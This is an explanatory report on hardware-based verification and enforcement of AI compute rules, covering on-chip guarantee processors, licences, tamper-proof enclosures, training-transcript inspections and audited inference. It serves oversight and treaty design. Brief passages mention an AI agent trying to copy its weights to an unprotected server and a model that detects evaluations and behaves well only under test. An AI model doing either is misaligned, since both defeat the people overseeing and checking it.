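Operation counts also take up unusually little data. To check how a developer trained a model, rather than how much compute the training took, the devices would need a record of each training step and the data it used. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record would grow by 10 kilobytes a second per chip. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte a second, or about 2.6 petabytes a month, so the devices would have to summarise the record continuously. They consider automatic checking of such records the most valuable breakthrough to aim for, but it still needs substantial research.

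### Signing a claim and blocking an operation

Each guarantee processor holds a private key and uses it to sign "receipts" for the work it has observed. One receipt might record that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a certain set of weights. Another guarantee processor can check the signatures, add up the numbers, and sign a shorter receipt stating that the weights with this hash took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer passes on only the last receipt. Petrie and colleagues point out that this works only if a program can derive the claim from the detailed records. For a vague claim, such as that a model is safe, a person would have to examine the records, perhaps in a room from which they could take nothing away.

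Blocking relies partly on the same cryptography. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor encrypts its chip's output and gives the key only to the declared recipients, so no other chip can use the output. The guarantee processor can also withhold instructions from its own chip, or block a step that would merge several intermediate results if their combined count is over the limit. None of this damages the chip, which can resume work when the operator fixes the problem.

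A single guarantee processor is an obvious target. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions, and going by the majority when they disagree. They concede that this may give a saboteur more components to target, since compromising one processor might be enough to disrupt the chip.

### What the enclosure does

The guarantee processor can't enforce anything if the owner cuts it out of the circuit, so the secure enclosure surrounds it along with the AI chip and the chip's memory. A fine conductor runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls, and a sensor measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and rapid changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the machine has no power.

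The right response to tampering depends on what the device is for. If it only verifies claims, it can erase its private key so that nobody can use the key to sign false claims. An even simpler enclosure would show inspectors that someone had opened it. But if the device enforces rules, the chip has to stop working permanently before an attacker can get around them.

One way to disable a chip when someone tampers with it is to scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through it. These are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage, which would stop the chip from working. This requires a new chip design. For existing chips, engineers could add capacitors that destroy the circuits with a surge, or possibly a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns very hot. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor,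 so that nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy a rival's data centre.

AI chips are difficult to enclose because they get so hot. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out what would happen if a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres had to lose its heat through two centimetres of copper. The temperature difference across the copper is the heat per unit of area, times the thickness, divided by copper's conductivity:

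700 ÷ (820 × 10⁻⁶) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 42 °C.

With the outside at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C, which is manageable. But Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and many new racks are liquid-cooled. Their coolant would have to be piped through the wall or exchange heat with a second loop outside it.

The chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours, and Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. With one chip in each enclosure, technicians could replace the whole unit. A larger enclosure would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside, and an attacker who opened it would get every chip it held.

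Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive enclosures for cryptographic devices for decades. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably break into the best current enclosures. Nobody seems to know how much this would cost per chip, which matters a great deal for a rule that someone could profitably break only by unlocking thousands of chips.

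### Firmware, retrofit or a new chip

Developers could install a guarantee processor in three ways. Petrie and Aarne give no per-chip price for any of them, but estimate that an outside group could develop a retrofitted version for $10 million to $100 million. The table summarises their comparison.

| Version | Cost and work involved | Security | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | No new parts, but the companies that make the components must help and sign the code | Limited by the chip's existing protections; outsiders cannot easily audit it | The fastest; 2–4 years for the full system |
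| Retrofit | New network cards or added boards, plus enclosures for existing machines | Better, but an attacker can separate the parts from the chip more easily | 2–4 years if integration goes smoothly |
| Custom hardware | A redesign by each chip manufacturer | The strongest, with the best access to data | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |

The last figure has two parts. Manufacturers might need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by Epoch AI. Even after that, people could still run models on them.

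Firmware could be a useful stopgap because AI chips already contain small general-purpose processors. Nvidia's chips reportedly have 10 to 40 each, and one of them has access to everything on the GPU. Retrofitting parts would suit chips from several manufacturers, including those in countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia models. But someone could divert the chips before the parts are added, so the supply chain would need guarding until then. Custom hardware avoids this problem if the guarantee processor is on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip.

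### Operating licences and embedded off-switches

An operating licence, the expiring permission that CNAS proposed, is a simpler control because the device does not need to analyse the work it runs. The licence can arrive by any route, including on a storage device carried into an isolated data centre. It can also require a minimum firmware version, which forces owners to install new rules, though an owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

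Some licensing schemes would only slow the chip. Ansari describes a version from the RAND Corporation in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 unlicensed chips would then do roughly the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into every chip. Each block would check the licence independently and control a small but essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks, rather than a single licence checker, without damaging the circuits they control.

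Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number (a nonce), which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that nonce alone, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops when none is left. Petrie designed the block to stop without a new licence because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room at an unknown address.

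As a simplification, suppose the whole chip has one allowance. A licence for 10²¹ operations on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ a second would last

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

of continuous work. The licence limits work rather than time, so a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance. An owner could build up a small reserve this way, but would lose it as soon as the power failed.

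The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to at most 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,

or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few, because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist glitching and to avoid leaking information through their power use. This may well be right, but it is not fatal to the design. Blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip.

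Random nonces are very unlikely to repeat. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. The signatures are a bigger worry, since a future quantum computer might be able to forge some of them. Petrie would therefore mix several types of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography.

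In that version, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. Five years of monthly licences, plus some extra for restarts, comes to about 100 licences. An eavesdropper who saw them all would have learned at most half of the bits, and on average would still have to guess 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations at one guess a second would take about a year.

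This kind of off-switch controls whether a chip runs, not what it computes. The authority would need other evidence to decide who should get a licence. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or types of work, but leaves the design of such licences to future research.

### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a rule forbids training a model beyond 10²⁶ FLOP until it has passed an evaluation, and a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that. With the flexHEG design that Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 and the later counting method, the rule might work as follows.

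1. The rule arrives as a firmware update, signed by whichever parties have authority over the rules. The operator restarts the chips, declares which of them will work together, and the guarantee processors exchange keys and set their counts to zero.
2. Training begins. The guarantee processors pass their logs along with the data and record the hash of everything that comes in from outside.
3. After about 29 days, the count reaches 10²⁶. The guarantee processors block any step that would take it higher, and one of them computes the hash of the current weights.
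4. An approved device runs the evaluation. The testers can supply it in encrypted form, so that the developer cannot train the model on the questions, and the developer can supply the weights in the same way. Both sides can check beforehand that the device will release only the result.
5. If the model passes, the device signs a receipt that links the result to the hash of the weights. The guarantee processors verify it and let training continue. If the model fails, they go on blocking until it has passed further tests or the developer has added whatever safeguards the rule requires.
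6. When the developer deploys the model, the chips that run it ask for a receipt too, and do not load the weights without one.

Training changes the weights, so the receipt from step 5 is soon out of date, and the rule would have to require new evaluations at intervals. If it required one every 10²⁵ FLOP, this developer would have to pause training about every three days, so the evaluation would need to be fast as well as automatic. A model that detected the test and behaved well only during it would still get a valid receipt.

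Developers might also try to avoid step 3 by dividing a model into parts. In some systems, largely separate networks handle different kinds of input. If a developer trained each one alone, with little traffic between them, the devices could mistake the parts for several small models. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller parts to limit how intelligent the whole system can be, but they call this an intuition, and it would need testing. They add that updated rules could account for the trick.

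### Keeping the weights on approved devices

The guarantee processors can also control where a model's weights go after training. Under the 2024 proposal, the weights of models above a certain compute threshold could leave the cluster only in encrypted form, and only other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. The developer could allow any such device to run the model, or only those of particular customers. Either way, customers could use the model privately but could not copy the weights, retrain them or remove the safeguards.

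A thief who copied the files would get nothing usable, and neither would an AI agent that tried to copy itself to an ordinary server. This approach would also make it harder to remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning, which takes too little compute for most monitoring to detect. Petrie and colleagues see it as one of the few ways compute governance could cover the widespread use of frontier models as well as their training.

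But this kind of containment also leaves the least room for failure. An attacker might have to modify thousands or millions of chips to escape a licensing rule on a useful scale. Petrie and Aarne note that breaking into one device could be enough to steal weights, and after that anyone could run the model on unprotected hardware. An enclosure that is secure enough to enforce licences may therefore be far too weak to prevent weight theft.

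### What a determined state could do

States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits with an ion beam. Petrie proposes placing the security circuits right next to essential ones, which would make such edits slow and risky. The most advanced chips also have features too small for common ion-beam tools to edit accurately. Ansari agrees that not even a state could afford to edit thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about sabotage in the supply chain. A flaw introduced in the design or at the factory would be present in every chip of a production run.

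A treaty would make such sabotage easier in one respect, because the states under inspection would probably want to help design the device. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that a state has subtly weakened against a particular kind of laser, and admit that flaws like this may be very hard to rule out. They mainly propose publishing the design and having each side take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. This should catch crude changes to the circuits, but not a weakness in the approved design that only one side understood.

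The keys that authorise licences are another weak point, however many security blocks each chip has. Anyone who stole them could unlock every chip, and destroying them would eventually stop every chip from working. Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence, keep backups of the keys in different places, and use different keys for different batches of chips.

Ansari responds to these problems by lowering the standard. The hardware can be breakable, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals and leaves evidence when a state cheats. This seems reasonable for verification, where the other side can respond once it finds the evidence. It is less reassuring for enforcement, because a state that has decided to break a treaty openly does not care what evidence it leaves.

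The original vision was for flexHEGs to enforce the rules entirely by themselves, with no authority needing to know where the devices were or who owned them. By April 2025 the designers, Petrie and colleagues, had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of where the chips are.

### How close any of this is to working

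In April 2026, Ansari rated how close 20 mechanisms were to deployment. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in production systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their variants differ.

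| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; classifying work by its usage patterns; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud companies refusing access; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Classification that withstands cheating; identity checks on customers; location checks by software; chip registers | Attestation with commercial hardware | Limits on networks outside the chip; supply-chain controls |
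| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of AI work; proof of training; flexHEG claims; attestation that withstands states | Embedded off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | | Control of training runs by several parties | Networking limits on the chip |

Ansari then compared the ratings with what different kinds of agreement would need. A national regulator could do a lot with the methods in the top two rows. But on-chip counting, proof of training, flexHEG claims and off-switches, which Ansari considers central to a multilateral treaty, all still require research. Physical inspection is the main method a treaty would need that inspectors could start using now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work by governments or chip companies could be further along.

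Only partial prototypes exist. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 a prototype could measure power use in detail. A year later, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated either the flexHEG or the embedded off-switch design, or tested one against physical attack.

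That is well behind the schedule the designers wanted. Petrie and Aarne argued that flexHEGs should be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that if manufacturers started on custom hardware in December 2026, it would displace older chips at the frontier between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, and estimates that governments could lose their leverage over chip production by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. On-chip checks introduced before 2030 will probably have to use firmware or retrofits, which a state with physical access to the chips may be able to defeat.

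## How could an outsider check a training run?

Shavit's 2023 scheme requires less of the chip than a guarantee processor would. The chip only has to save a fingerprint of its memory now and then, and inspectors later check the fingerprints against records the developer keeps. The scheme can therefore detect a violation but not block one. Shavit assumes a "covert" cheat, who will break a rule only while still appearing to comply, and refusing to admit inspectors would suggest guilt.

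### Fingerprints, transcripts and inspectors

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and spread them over many chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy its shard to the developer's storage, and compute the copy's hash. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that the developer cannot alter, or sign it and send it to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before each copy is made.

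An inspector can't interpret a single shard of a model's weights on its own. But the shard contains millions or billions of numbers produced by particular code, data and random choices, and a different honest run would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. Shavit therefore proposes that developers keep a training transcript for every run, containing the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints of the full weights. Inspectors would receive only hashes of these files. Small runs would need transcripts too, because inspectors can't tell from one shard how large the run was.

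The inspectors then pick chips at random. They visit each chip or have it shipped to a neutral site, then check its serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer takes the matching transcript to a "trusted cluster", a small, isolated group of chips that both sides have checked. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the training from one checkpoint to a later one, and compares the result with the developer's. It can also run any test the rule requires, such as a program that adds up the operations. The inspectors learn only whether the developer passed.

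These checks would not help if the developer could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about. An international consortium would therefore track each chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory, which the random inspections would also help verify.

If every part of the scheme works, inspectors can say with a known probability that no monitored chip took part in a large training run that broke the rule. That guarantee would not cover some chips. Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so would exempt a fraction of chips at first. Hundreds of thousands of older chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. The scheme also assumes that the most dangerous models will still need large training runs on data-centre chips.

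### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of the records would expose a violation, and inspectors check n of them at random. Each check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one check finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1 per cent, a 90 per cent chance of detection takes

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 230 samples.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 230 samples are enough for ten thousand records or ten million. The fraction f matters much more. At f = 0.1 per cent, the inspectors need about 2,300 samples, so small violations take much more work to catch.

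In Shavit's version, the records are chips. Take a developer who owns 100,000 H100-class chips and secretly spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at full speed, the run needs about 4,030 chips, or 4.03 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, there is a 95 per cent chance that it saves at least one in a month. A single random inspection therefore exposes the run with probability

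0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038,

and a 90 per cent chance of catching it takes about 60 inspections over the year, or five a month. The table gives some of Shavit's other results, on the same assumptions.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year if the developer owns 100,000 chips | If the developer owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
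| Projected model | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| Larger projected model | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Too few chips to train it in a year | 58 |

Shavit also estimated that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Twice as many chips would require about twice as many inspectors.

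Changing the number of chips does little to help a developer avoid detection. If the developer uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to include one of them, but there are more inspections, and Shavit found that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

A fingerprint from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, so inspectors who wanted to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to plan their inspections around a limit of 5 × 10²⁵. The 90 per cent figure is the chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end, when the weights already exist and someone may have copied them. Inspectors could look for unfinished runs by setting a lower threshold,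 but this would require more inspections.

### Forged transcripts and honest noise

A developer who trained on banned data might hand over a transcript that lists permitted data instead. A forged transcript is one that differs substantially from what the developer did but still passes the inspectors' checks. The crudest forgery would be to claim that a fingerprint was taken from the random starting weights, before any training.

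Re-running everything would expose most forgeries but would take as much compute as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, originally to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The verifier picks some neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and accepts the result if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε.

Here W is the checkpoint in the transcript, W′ is the one the re-run produced, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will tolerate.

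Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and one copy of its weights takes up about 810 gigabytes (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). Suppose Meta had divided the run into 10,000 segments and inspectors re-ran 230 of them. Assuming a re-run always exposes a fake, they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding one if 1 per cent of the segments were faked. The re-runs would use 2.3 per cent of the original compute, or about 25 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. With 100,000 segments, re-running 230 would take two and a half days, but Meta would have to store 81 petabytes of weights instead of 8.1.

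The verifier needs to tolerate small differences, because re-running part of a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, even when the developer has reported it honestly. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Every training step builds on the one before, so the differences accumulate, which is another reason to re-run short segments.

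Developers can remove much of this variation by recording the random seeds and the order of the data, and by using GPU routines that always add in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that such routines slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The trusted cluster may also need to use the same type of chip as the developer. The checker can accept small remaining differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for checking fine-tuning in which the recomputed numbers may differ slightly, but hashes must match exactly to show that nobody altered the records.

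A tolerance that is too tight fails honest developers, but one that is too loose can let a forger pass off a false training history as noise. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found fundamental weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning scheme, which had no formal proof of security. Other researchers have published forgeries that pass its checks.

Treaty inspectors would have an even harder job than someone settling an ownership dispute, where the forger is a thief who has the finished model but not the true training transcript, and who wants to spend less than the training cost. A developer hiding a violation has the true transcript and might be willing to pay for twice the compute. Shavit calls this problem "proof of training transcript" and sets out what a solution must do, but leaves finding one to later research.

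The most promising defence is to make developers commit to their code and data by having a chip log the hash of both before training starts. At that point the developer does not know what weights the run will produce or when the chips will save them, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to the right fingerprint. It is unclear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during the run. Requiring every run to start from weights generated by a short random seed would also help, because it would stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones.

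*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines re-running a few segments of training with tests that need little enough compute to apply to every segment. It also looks for odd jumps in the model's error and in how far the weights move between checkpoints. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know which tests to prepare for. That would probably deter most companies, but it is a weak basis for a treaty between states that have the resources to practise forging training records.

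### Accounting for the rest of the computing

A genuine transcript shows that a developer did one declared piece of work. Baker and colleagues break the larger task into four claims, and a party is compliant only if all of them are true:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work meets the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to matter.

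Re-running segments tests the first claim, and running evaluations or searching the data tests the second. For the third, inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use and see whether the declared work accounts for it. But a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work really ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that it did, so inspectors would also need re-runs or cryptographic proofs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the developer can later show that the declared work explains the traffic. Finding hidden data centres is a separate problem, and transcripts cannot help with it.

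A sensible cheat will target the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors would catch a forged transcript 99 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the whole system will catch such a cheat only about 30 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent ways to check each claim. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

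| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Chips sign records of what they run | Some features are common, but probably not robust; fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis needs research |
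| Analog sensors with re-runs | Sensors such as power meters estimate the total work, and trusted chips re-run samples | Can fit existing data centres, but tests for forgeries and models of power use need research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well people lie |
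| National intelligence | States gather evidence by spying | Already possible, but hard for other countries to verify |

The layers that rely on people are the only ones available at short notice. They work better when AI projects are large, because more people are in a position to report cheating. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A state could still give the work to a small, closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research would reduce the number of people who know enough to report cheating. They could outline a plausible answer to every kind of cheating they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

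### Proving training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that certain code and data produced certain weights, while keeping all three secret. Verifying such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is hard. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, it involves randomness, and each step depends on the last.

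*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the time and memory needed to prove low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proofs are slow because they must account for every intermediate value and use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so a single GPU can do it only by handling one layer at a time.

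Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the training itself. At that rate, proving a three-month run on the same hardware would take 125,000 years.

A developer could instead prove only how the finished model scores on a test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. The developer cannot train the model on the test, because the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses it. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and verification took less than half a second. This may be the most useful kind of proof for a treaty in the near future, but it does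 not show anything about how the developer trained the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to verify the training itself by sampling its calculations. Before the run, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. During the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and the auditor's devices hash the traffic between servers. The auditor can then pick any step. The developer re-runs it and proves that randomly chosen numbers from the calculation match both the published hashes and the declared procedure. By the formula above, 4,605 samples leave about one chance in 10²⁰ of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the entries. The proof can also include a running total of operations, so that it fails if the total exceeds a cap.

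They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that pays for making the arithmetic repeatable, and the proofs would cost extra. They estimate that a full proof of one training step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours, so proving 230 steps would take 69 days. They expect a mixture of full proofs and cheaper checks to cost less than 1 per cent of the training budget.

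Nobody has built the system, and its designers list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, was done correctly in the arithmetic GPUs actually use. Nobody has done this for a language model with even a million parameters, and if it is infeasible, the design will have to change. Hardware faults are a subtler problem, because a run of this size may contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and an auditor cannot tell a single error from deliberate tampering.

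The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. These are large omissions, since post-training can take more compute than pre-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, discussed proofs about training mainly as a direction for future research.

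### What a checked transcript can support

Claims about compute are the easiest to support. The transcript gives the model's size and everything it processed, so a program can add up the operations, and re-runs can confirm a sample. The total has to include earlier runs and discarded attempts, as it does when operations are counted on the chip.

It is harder to show that a developer left certain data out. A trusted cluster could search all the declared data for the genomes of dangerous viruses, for example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof for fine-tuning that fails if the developer uses anything outside an approved dataset or exceeds a quota. For a full training run, though, re-running a sample of segments is unlikely to catch a small amount of undeclared data. If only one of the 10,000 segments in the Llama example used such data, inspectors who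 re-ran 230 would have a 2.3 per cent chance of finding it.

A transcript can also show which evaluation the developer ran on a checkpoint, the score, and how far training had progressed by then. The trusted cluster can repeat the evaluation to confirm the score. Inspectors could therefore check whether the developer followed a rule requiring a test every 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

These checks don't show that the model is safe, because an untrustworthy model that recognised it was being evaluated could get the same scores as a trustworthy one. The training transcript also ends at the last checkpoint, so it would not reveal any later fine-tuning on unmonitored chips.

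## How could an outsider check what running models do?

Once a model is in use, an outsider would want to know what the data centre is running. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives examples of claims a company or state might have to support in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, such as that certain chips are only doing inference, or that the model a laboratory uses for its own AI research has passed particular evaluations. A treaty could also ban some uses of an approved model.

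A training run is one long job with one set of records, while inference consists of a huge number of short jobs for different people. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Inspectors could examine only a tiny fraction of those requests. The company would not want to share even that fraction, because the requests contain customers' private data and inspectors would need the model's weights to re-run them.

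The example rules on approved models and banned uses come from Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, which also describes a system that could check a sample of requests without showing them to the inspectors. Nobody has built the whole system, though many of its parts exist.

### Following one request

The chips that run a large model are grouped in pods of up to a few hundred, and the chips within a pod exchange data very quickly. Much less data has to pass between a pod and the outside world, since prompts go in and text comes out. The verifier puts a network tap on that link to copy everything that passes through. Taps are ordinary equipment. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and time-stamp traffic on its trading network in Frankfurt, and telephone companies use taps for court-ordered surveillance.

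In Cankaya's design, a single request would go through these steps:

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap records both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers, engineers' remote sessions and other customers' requests.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends out only the hashes. Both sides store them and note when they arrived.
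3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that explains which hashes belong to which request or file.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated "auditing environment" inside its own data centre.
5. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, reassemble the request and the answer, and re-run the request on the declared model.
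6. They then check whether the work was inference or training, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether the output suggests a banned use.
7. If the computers agree, a result in a format that both sides have approved beforehand goes to the operator and the verifier. For a clean check, it can be as little as the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass the check, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all requests broke the rules. This follows from the same sampling formula that applies to training segments, and it holds whether the fleet answered a million requests or 17 billion. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator that wanted to cheat would have to anticipate methods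 that do not exist yet.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The operator might worry that the verifier's tap sends out secrets along with the hashes, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator then recomputes the hashes to check that they are genuine. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator passed the hashes on unchanged. The splitters are just fused strands of glass, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

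The auditing environment uses the same principle. It contains at least three small clusters from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and nothing leaves the environment unless their outputs match. Cankaya cites a precedent from nuclear arms control, a system called CIVET that analysed radiation readings from warheads but showed inspectors only whether each warhead had passed.

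### When a re-run does not match

An operator that cannot produce data to match a hash fails the check outright. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The operator may have lied about the model, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory. If harmless faults spoiled one re-run in a million, a verifier who checked 10,000 requests a day would see an innocent mismatch about every 100 days, and each one would look like cheating at first.

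Faults can also cause mismatches, so the treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation. But the checks will not deter anyone if the operator can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but does not specify the procedure. Investigating them may be the least technical problem in the design, but it could well be one of the hardest, because investigators would want to see exactly the data the system is meant to protect.

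Exact re-runs would at least reduce innocent mismatches. Cankaya proposes that operators record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. A program can then reproduce the original arithmetic, including its rounding errors, even on different hardware. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, but has not yet optimised the program for speed.

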